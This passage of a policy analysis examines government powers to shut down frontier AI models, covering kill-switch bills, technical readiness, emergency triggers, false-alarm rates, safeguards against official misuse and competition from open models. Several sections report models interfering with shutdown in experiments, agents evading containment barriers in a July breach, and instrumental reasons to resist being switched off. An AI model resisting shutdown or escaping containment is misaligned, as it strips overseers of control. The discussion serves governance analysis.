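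A separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. Lieu opposes federal standards that prevent states from going further, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing.

### What engineers need before they can obey an order

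To shut down a model, a company has to know where the model is running, so it needs a current list of its servers and of every copy at a cloud provider. A government that wants to check the list, or to act without the company, also has to know where the large collections of AI chips are.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded how ready the tools are that a government might use to shut down an AI system. A high grade means no technological hurdle remains, a medium grade means the tool still needs significant work, and a low grade means no working prototype exists. They call the grades preliminary.

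| Tool | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting and continuously monitoring data centers | High |
| Kill switches and other controls for a whole data center | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centers | Medium |
| Securing model weights | Medium |
| Chips that can prove their location remotely | Low |
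| Chips or software that restrict what a machine may compute | Low |

By these grades, a government could already build a crude shutdown mechanism, such as one that switches off a whole building. It would still need the developer's help to reliably block one model while letting a hospital's work continue on the same chips.

A shutdown also has to cut off customers' access to the model and the model's access to everything it can act on. An agent may hold passwords, payment details and permission to use other companies' software. It may also have started programs on other machines, and these can keep running after the model stops. *The Law of Stop* distinguishes revoking an agent's identity and authorizations altogether from withdrawing only some of its permissions or tools. Partial withdrawal lets useful work continue, but someone has to know which permissions are dangerous.

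Stopping the machines is fairly simple when the developer controls them and cooperates. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5, according to the headline of an Axios article that *The Law of Stop* cites. This is good evidence that a company can withdraw a commercial model quickly, but it is little evidence about stopping a model spread across machines unknown to the company.

After a shutdown, investigators will need evidence. Cutting the power can erase a machine's working memory, so engineers should already be saving agents' actions and messages where the agents cannot alter them. METR had incomplete records for its July investigation. Preserving the weights also helps, because investigators can run the model again under controlled conditions, but the company then has to guard a dangerous model instead of deleting it.

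Finally, anyone who depends on the model needs a fallback. *The Law of Stop* compares shutting down a model to stopping a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release operators wanted to prevent, and to a railway, where stopping one train disrupts others. A hospital or power company would need time to switch to another system, which it would have to test beforehand.

Fable 5 already had a limited fallback of this kind. Its filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so users could still get an answer. An earlier version may be enough for customer service but of little use to a security team that relied on the newer model's skill.

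### When a shutdown fails

A stop button can fail because nobody uses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* uses this case to argue that a technical means of stopping something is useless unless people know when to use it and feel able to do so. An engineer who would have to disable a product that earns millions of dollars a day has more reason to hesitate than a passenger.

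*The Law of Stop* also examines about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical ability for physical harms and cases involving AI agents. The kill switch bill would require the technical ability and create the legal authority. The percentages are rough because two language models classified the cases and reported incidents are not a representative sample.

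A shutdown power is hardest to apply to stolen or published copies of a model, because an order to the developer does not affect them. Barnett and colleagues therefore consider weight security and limits on publication essential to most plans for a halt.

A model might also resist being shut down. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, so a capable agent could have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody designed it to. *The Law of Stop* cites a proof that no ordinary penalty for disobedience is large enough to guarantee obedience, so the stop command would have to take priority over every other goal. In experiments, some leading models have interfered with a shutdown that would have left their task unfinished.

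This evidence supports putting the means of stopping a model outside it, for example in its network connection and power supply. *The Law of Stop* cites the July breach as a sign that strategic resistance is no longer confined to the laboratory. That is partly right. The agents got around barriers meant to contain them, but they did not prevent OpenAI from ending the test runs.

The switch could become a weakness. According to Reason, an "internet kill switch" that Congress considered in 2010 failed partly because critics feared that central control would create a single point of failure. Under Lieu's bill each company would keep its own controls, so an attacker who broke into a government system could not turn off every model at once, but could still try to take over one company's switch or forge an order.

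### Stop powers in Europe and South Korea

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a category that includes frontier models. The United States lacks this power. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since August 2026. A developer that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, equal to 15 days of the highest American fine.

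The Commission can act before ten deaths or a loss of control. But its power is better suited to a dispute over compliance than to an attack in progress, because Article 93 sets no emergency timetable and lets the Commission begin with a structured dialogue. The power also mainly covers models on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only internally would be difficult to reach.

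The act will require AI systems in high-risk uses to have a stop button or a similar procedure that brings them to a safe halt. Organizations that use such a system will have to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. *The Law of Stop* objects that these provisions do not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence is enough or when the system may resume.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only when a government agency requests it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," but the governor vetoed it.

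*The Law of Stop* surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart. Lieu's bill would do better than most on preservation but, like the rest, does not fully explain when to restart.

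As a remedy, it proposes spreading the ability to stop a system across several parties. The developer, the cloud provider and the business using an agent would each have to be able to halt their part, and the government would have emergency power over the computing infrastructure. This would make a single failure less dangerous, but more people could stop a system by mistake.

### Amodei's proposal to block training and release

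On November 30, the day Anthropic announced its training delay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would intervene much earlier than Lieu's. He lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing" the frontier.

Government agencies or licensed outside testers would run the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as public release. Under the pacing principle, the government could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

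A law like this could have covered the research model in the July breach, while Lieu's bill probably would not have. But it is closer to a standing approval system than to an emergency power, and it requires someone to decide what counts as a matching improvement, which the frontier companies have found difficult even for their own models.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems* (Wheatley, 2026) reported Amodei's call for this power on June 10, two days before the government restricted Anthropic's own models. The company objected to how officials had imposed the restriction. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but only through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

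Other critics think the November plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build such systems first.

### OpenAI's call for shared limits

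OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders call for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it without designing a new test for every ability. But perplexity alone is a poor measure of danger, since a model may learn to use tools or break into computers without getting better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore combine it with other evaluations and base the first limit on whether people can still monitor the model.

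The proposal gives no figures for its limits and doesn't say who would enforce them. Sam Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal is useful mainly as a leading developer's admission that it wants limits on itself and its rivals. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A law could fix that more reliably than a statement of principles.

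### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted, he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that a small firm customizing many models for business customers cannot.

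David Sacks also expects delay. In August, he compared an earlier proposal for testing and approval before release to a "DMV for AI," a reference to the American offices where drivers wait for licenses (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up*, 2026). He thinks models would sit in a queue while China moved ahead. He also argues that companies that want to slow down do not need permission from Washington (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

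The charge of regulatory capture is weak against Lieu's bill, because its thresholds exempt almost every company Sacks wants to protect. It is stronger against Amodei's plan, which could burden small firms if its testing requirements applied widely. Some people want them to apply widely, and Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones anyone can download and alter. Lawmakers who accept that concern will have to accept more of the cost Sacks describes or pay for the testing with public money.

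Amodei's motives are hard to judge from outside. He asks Congress to tighten controls on chip exports to China and act against distillation, both of which would help Anthropic commercially. But he also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new law, and he would let states pass stricter rules, both of which a company that wanted regulation only for its own protection would probably oppose.

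Companies can slow down on their own, as Sacks says, but each will limit how much it slows down while its competitors continue. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost." Amodei argues that a single company can endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary promises, so only a legal requirement can bind every company.

### Would a mandate create a false baseline?

Adam Thierer raised a different objection from Sacks's. He told Reason that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

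This is a danger for broad rules about testing. Zvi, who supports Amodei's principles, thinks a developer could easily game a required risk report if it wanted to. Continued liability would help with harms that a company can afford to pay for, because a company that met the legal minimum but acted carelessly could still lose in court.

Thierer's objection is less convincing for the ability to shut a model down. A legal minimum lowers standards only if companies would otherwise have done more, and *The Law of Stop* finds no frontier developer's safety framework that provides for halting a model already in operation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees the companies could do it. OpenAI's Control Room shows that at least one of them is building such tools anyway. Requiring companies to have these tools, and to run regular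 drills to prove they work, would leave them free to build something better.

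## Who should decide that there is an emergency, and how could misuse be prevented?

The safest arrangement is probably to let one named official order mild, brief measures on limited evidence, and to require stronger evidence and a judge's approval for anything harsher or longer. No available trigger is accurate enough to justify a shutdown by itself, and most alarms would probably be false. The United States also lacks agreed tests for quickly telling a real emergency from a false one, and may lack the staff to do so.

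### What could trigger a response

Testing a model's abilities can reveal a danger before anyone has misused the model. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require a government review before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

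This review, like the government's voluntary framework, would miss models that developers use only internally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants to close this gap. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before internal use too.

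A test also finds only the dangers its designers thought of. Around the beginning of December, the NSA called for immediate upgrades to cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *AI #197*, Zvi warns that AI will gain abilities in ways nobody considered in advance. A reviewer with a fixed list of dangers could approve a model that has just gained a dangerous ability missing from the list.

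Even a well-chosen test can give a misleading result. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) notes that a system's abilities come from the model, the computing power it uses and its scaffolding (the software built around it). The same weights might therefore pass a test and later fail it because someone has written better tools. The advocacy group recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that breaks into a simplified test network may fail against a real one with people defending it.

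A confirmed incident is better evidence, but it comes later. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly relies on this kind of trigger. An incident can also be hard to confirm. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when the November outages hit airlines, banks and email, federal officials called them separate technical failures, but lawmakers were skeptical and asked for more transparency. An official would have to decide whether to shut down a model during a similar dispute about the cause.

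Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model before it causes harm. Officials would have to show that they could foresee the model soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. Officials would therefore have to prove a forecast without a comparable event to base it on.

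Intelligence about a planned theft could warn a company before any weights are stolen. But spies may misunderstand what they hear, and a hostile government could plant a false plan to disrupt an American company. The company usually cannot check the evidence because it is secret. A theft may also happen without any warning. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights and has more extensive access to American frontier models than the US government does.

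The right response to this trigger causes fairly little disruption, however. A developer can restrict access to its weights for a week without taking the model away from customers, so officials can reasonably act on an uncertain report.

An official's judgment is the fastest trigger and the only one that covers dangers nobody listed, but it is also the easiest to abuse. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) accept that the executive branch can move very quickly but think it unwise to rely on it in its "capricious" state. Officials may also fail to act when they should. President Trump responded publicly to the November outages by saying "It's life" and suggesting that big companies have to deal with such problems. The outages had ordinary causes, so he may have been right, but the same attitude could delay a response to a real attack.

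### Why most alarms would be false

Real emergencies are rare, so even a good test produces mostly false alarms. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 1 alert in 100 concerns a real emergency, and that officials have a test that catches 90 percent of the real cases but also flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 alerts, the results would be:

| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
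|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged cases are real, or about 15 percent. The test wrongly flags only 5 percent of harmless alerts, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber real emergencies. Reducing that rate to 1 percent would help a great deal, but just over half of the flagged cases would still be false.

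A 15 percent chance that an alarm is real can still justify shutting down a model. There are 5.5 false alarms for each real emergency, so shutting down every flagged model would be worthwhile if the harm prevented in a real emergency were more than 5.5 times the harm done by a needless shutdown. That would easily be true for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that finds minor software flaws. The public might also stop tolerating shutdowns after several hundred needless ones.

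A second test would make it more likely that a flagged case is real. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 of the 90 real cases and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so roughly 77 percent of the cases flagged by both tests would be real. But requiring both tests would miss 19 of the 100 emergencies instead of 10. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a model that detects one test may detect the other.

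This is why many proposals escalate the response in steps. After a first warning, the developer might save its records, tighten access to the weights and watch the model more closely while experts run a second test. If the danger still looked real, officials could require the company to disable one ability, and then the whole model. Each step would be more disruptive than the last but based on better evidence. Going through every step could take too long, so the law should let an official skip steps when an AI agent could copy itself elsewhere before the second test was finished.

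Grading requires some agreement about severity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks. It gives each jailbreak zero to three points for how much dangerous ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the added ability matters most, so a jailbreak gets a low rating if attackers could do the same thing with existing tools, even if it is easy to find.

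The jailbreak behind the June order would probably have scored low, if Anthropic is right that several weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed score, both sides could have seen what they were arguing about. But the forum is taking comments on the draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then. The forum's founders would also use the scale to rate failures in their own products, so the government would need someone able to check the scores.

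### Can the government judge a frontier model?

Some of the necessary tests do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, finds that the framework's main requirements depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that are not yet available. It expects developing them to take several years. Hiring more officials would not solve the problem immediately, because they would lack a reliable procedure to follow.

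The government has advantages over private testers. Gottheimer argues that outside organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace an official review. A tester without a clearance cannot see intelligence about a planned theft or compare a model's attacks with classified ones. But in an emergency, the government may be unable to use specialists it has not already cleared.

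Money is another constraint. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal year 2027, including more than $60 million to fill critical positions. At least $5 million would be available for AI-assisted attack exercises and automated security assessments. This $5 million is roughly four times what OpenAI spent on just its October search for Linux flaws.

Agencies have been slow to respond even when a company told them about a danger. Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, writing for the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, estimate that roughly two months passed between the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos and a coordinated government response. They question whether 30 days of early access would be enough. They warn that the June executive order created a second model-testing system, led by the NSA, alongside the one at the Center for AI Standards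 and Innovation (CAISI), so a developer may not know which agency to contact.

Bills and drafts from 2026 would divide the responsibility even further. The largest new institution would be a cabinet department for AI, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would approve advanced models and could order dangerous ones disabled (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

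| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | Block a release or issue an emergency halting order |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Make recommendations that a developer must generally follow before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Halt a model |
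| Sanders and Casar's bill | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Disconnect, modify or disable a system |
| California's November report | State government | Issue an emergency shutdown order |

No agency is a perfect choice to decide that there is an emergency. The Commerce Department includes CAISI, but it also promotes American business. The Department of Homeland Security includes CISA, which helps victims of cyberattacks. The NSA knows the most about hacking, but it may also want powerful models for its own operations. The agency with the best technical staff should therefore advise on an emergency order, and an official at another agency should sign it.

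Whoever leads, the government could gain the power to stop a model before it can use that power well. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. The early start is defensible because an emergency could happen in the meantime. But for more than a year, the secretary would rely on existing staff, the companies' own tests, and whatever officials could learn from outside.

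### Resident examiners and a common hazard scale

Permanent examiners inside AI companies would reduce that dependence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated in November, proposes such examiners and a common hazard scale. It names no author, lawmaker or organization, and who issued it has not been established, so readers cannot tell whose interests the plan serves or who would have to defend it.

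*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies write the scale together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents before publishing the scale, which could expose a poor definition early. If the July breach and a harmless jailbreak ended up at the same level, for instance, the scale would need more work.

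Federal examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development that the safeguards matched the risk. The closest comparison is the Defense Contract Management Agency, which stations Pentagon staff in weapons manufacturers' plants. The examiners could review only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions. That limit would be hard to maintain, since delaying a dangerous model is both a security decision and a business one. The plan does not specify how many examiners each company would have or whether they could stop anything themselves.

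Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates such details with a fictional company, Unicorn AI. A resident team of 10 to 12 examiners studies the company's records and meets regularly with its safety staff. A separate team from a national laboratory tests each new model. The company gives notice 45 days before using a model internally, and the testers have 30 days to examine a version without its usual safeguards. If they find nothing, the company can go ahead.

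In the story, the testers get further with cyberattacks than Unicorn's own staff did. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and the company has seven days to answer. Meanwhile, the company stops using the model internally, as its own published rules require. No emergency order is needed. Such orders would be reserved for imminent, severe harm that the existing standards did not anticipate.

Separating the two teams is sensible. The resident examiners know the company well enough to notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two. They could also save days in an emergency, because they would already have clearances and know which engineer to ask. The visiting testers see every developer's models and have less reason to protect one company's reputation.

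But Unicorn is the twelfth company in the fictional system. If every company had a team of that size, the government would need 120 to 144 resident examiners, plus the testers. AI companies would compete for the same people, presumably offering much higher salaries.

Having examiners present does not guarantee that they will act, either. *The Frontier Scenario* compares them to the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An AI examiner who has watched a company manage many small problems might also be slow to recognize a large one.

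### How officials could misuse the power

An official who can switch off one company's model can send its customers to a rival. The threat alone may make a company drop a lawsuit or accept a military contract. The August court ruling against Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic shows that this danger is real. An official could also favor a company by ignoring its violations, which would be harder to notice because there would be no order to challenge.

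Secrecy makes both kinds of misuse easier. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of voluntary reviews or say who took part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. That claim goes further than the public record, which contains one order to Anthropic and one request to OpenAI. There may have been others, but outsiders cannot check.

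*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a good compromise in which officials publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model but keep the test questions secret. For decades, export rules have included public technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government has kept its methods of assessment classified. A developer might try to keep its scores just below a published threshold, but this would be harder without knowing the questions.

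Emergency powers also tend to be extended to new uses and to remain in force. Presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act mainly to impose sanctions until 2025, when President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the act did not authorize the tariffs, but by then importers had been paying them for about a year.

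Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a notice. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court rejected legislative vetoes of this kind in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress then needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him.

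The remaining danger is that emergency measures could concentrate power in a few organizations. Stephen Pimentel's essay *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (The Blaze, 2026) describes the June executive order as a compact between security agencies and a few developers. Pimentel doubts that the rural hospitals and community banks the order is supposed to protect have the cleared staff to use what the agencies learn. An emergency order could leave such institutions further behind. When the government restored access to Mythos 5 on June 26, it chose which organizations could use the model. If officials did this with a much more capable model, the agencies and their chosen partners could have an advantage over everyone else for as long as the emergency lasted.

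### Which checks would slow a response?

An emergency order could lapse after a set period, such as 14 days, unless officials produced new evidence. An expiry date does not delay the initial response, but staff have to prepare a renewal while they are still handling the crisis, and a busy agency might let a necessary order lapse. Time limits on individual orders are more useful than a limit on the law itself, because Congress often renews laws. In 2001 it gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

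Gottheimer's bill has a similar problem, since it allows a developer to release its model if the government does not finish its review on time. This prevents officials from blocking a company by doing nothing, but it also means that a developer could release a dangerous model because the government had too few testers to finish the review.

In written findings, the official would identify the model, summarize the evidence, explain why a milder measure was not enough and say what would end the order. The June letter to Anthropic lacked most of this. Writing the findings might take an hour or two, so if AI agents were attacking a hospital, the official could give the order by telephone and write them within a day. Secret evidence could go in an annex for the judge.

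Court review can take the most time. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before halting a model and would bar every other federal agency from suspending it. This offers strong protection against a political grudge, which Anthropic has experienced. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, so spending even one day preparing a case would have used up half that time.

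Surveillance law offers a faster model. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can approve urgent surveillance before applying to a court, but must apply within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials stop a model immediately but require them to defend the decision in court within a week. Unlike the target of secret surveillance, the developer would know about the order and could argue against it. Courts can also rule quickly in urgent cases. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. A developer could still permanently lose customers during a week offline, so the government might have to pay compensation if a court found the order unjustified.

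Officials can report to Congress after acting, so reporting need not cause delay. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees about serious incidents. It is less clear who should follow up. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants a single committee for AI, while Senator Ted Cruz says that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense." A report also has limited force if the president supports the order, because Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority to overturn the order.

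Independent auditors could check whether a company's account of an incident is accurate. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Brundage and many co-authors (2026) find that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has nevertheless told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. According to California's report, such audits should assess risks accurately and not be a formality.

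Auditors are too slow to approve an emergency order. Anthropic's draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, which is longer than the July attack lasted. Auditors are more useful before and after a crisis. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan that would give them the access they need to investigate serious incidents. They could also examine the government's evidence after an order ends and publish how often its alarms were false.

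## Do emergency measures help when rivals and open models are close behind?

Emergency measures can still help when rivals are only months behind, but some help much more than others. Securing a model's weights is especially valuable in a close race, because a rival that stole them would catch up at once. A long pause by one company achieves much less unless people use the time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. A joint halt would keep rivals from catching up during the pause, but the United States and China have agreed only to talk and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

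### The race objection

Suppose an American company finds that its new model can break into most computers, and it locks the model away for a year. Five months later, a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. The American company has delayed the spread of this capability by five months, but it has lost customers and a year of progress, and American defenders have gone without the best tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

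The rival's model may also be easier to misuse. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. A pause by a careful company could therefore push some users to a model with weaker safeguards.

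In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be any talks with China about AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, a country that gave up its lead might also lose its chance of a joint agreement.

The objection holds only if a rival will soon reach the same ability without stealing it and nobody will make good use of the months before then.

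### How far behind the open models are

The best recent measurement of the gap between open and closed models covers hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, finds that the best open-weight Chinese models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. According to the Manhattan Institute, these tasks include finding and exploiting software flaws, working out how a program functions without its source code, and breaking into web applications. The gap could be longer or shorter for biological weapons and AI research, which the figure does not cover.

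Lohn estimates the gap in overall ability between Chinese and American models at about half a year, which is only a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Unreleased models could also make the true gap wider than outsiders can measure.

Most of the 2026 halts were much shorter than even the smallest of these lags. The table below compares three delays with a lead of four to seven months, assuming the company makes no progress during the delay and its rivals continue at their usual speed.

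| Delay | Length | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days | 9% | 5% |
| Anthropic's postponed training run | 6 weeks | 34% | 20% |
| The longest wait Amodei wants the law to require | 90 days | 74% | 42% |

These figures overstate how much progress would be lost, because research continued at Anthropic and Amodei's wait would stop a company only from using a new model to build the next one. Still, they suggest that the race objection is weak against a halt of a week or two and fairly strong against a pause of several months by one company or country.

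### What a few months can buy

A few months may be enough to repair the most important software. In May, Bessent said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their vulnerabilities, and would do the same with smaller banks. The Daily Signal quotes him as being confident of a "smooth transition." His statements are evidence of effort, but not of how many flaws the banks fixed or how long it took. OpenAI's Linux project shows that AI can find flaws and write patches quickly, although installing the patches takes longer.

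This reply supports giving a model to defenders first rather than taking it away from everyone. The June order cut off even the trusted partners who were supposed to use Mythos 5 for defense. The reply is less convincing for biological weapons, since no software update can protect people from a pathogen. Companies that sell synthetic DNA might use the time to screen orders more carefully, but that would only make an attack harder.

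Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers, to finish investigating the July breach. It would have had a weaker tool if open models had lagged further behind the frontier.

Another reply is that security preserves the lead, because a rival five months behind would catch up the day it stole the weights. Deleting spare copies and reducing access also delays a developer far less than a long pause. The logic is sound, but the size of the benefit is unknown because nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights.

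There are more accusations, and perhaps more evidence, of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. If he is right, even perfect protection of the weights would not have preserved Anthropic's lead. Restricting access to Fable might have, because distillation requires collecting the model's answers.

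The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes protecting developers from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft and distillation. In exchange, developers would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. This would remove one legal obstacle to a joint response, but it would also increase the number of powerful models that cannot be recalled. The think tank concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish.

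There is little evidence for another hope some people have, that the most dangerous systems will be the hardest to copy. The weights of today's top open models fit on a portable drive, and a more dangerous model is not necessarily harder to copy.

A better version of this reply is that a thief who copies a model may not have the computing power to run it at scale. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and a thief with a handful of chips could not run that many at full speed. Barnett notes that if a model is dangerous only when run with a great deal of computing power, running it that way may be feasible only in large data centers, which governments can watch more easily. That would not help against a model that is dangerous on a few chips. Developers might one day build models that work only on particular hardware, but Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype in 2025.

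### Published weights and export controls

An emergency order works only if someone can carry it out. This is harder after a developer publishes a model's weights, because thousands of people may have copies, many of them outside the United States.

The government could still ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. This would make the model less convenient to use and might slow its spread in the first few hours, but it would not affect anyone who had already downloaded it. It could also disrupt a lot of legitimate work. By April 2026, Chinese developers' models were handling more than 45 percent of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models.

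Export law has a similar weakness, because American export rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on advanced model weights also exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule a few months later. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints."

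The Commerce Department could try to require a license before an American developer publishes a model's weights, while the developer still has the only copies. Like any limit on publishing weights, this would raise unsettled questions about free speech. The department has no comparable control over a Chinese developer that decides to publish its own model.

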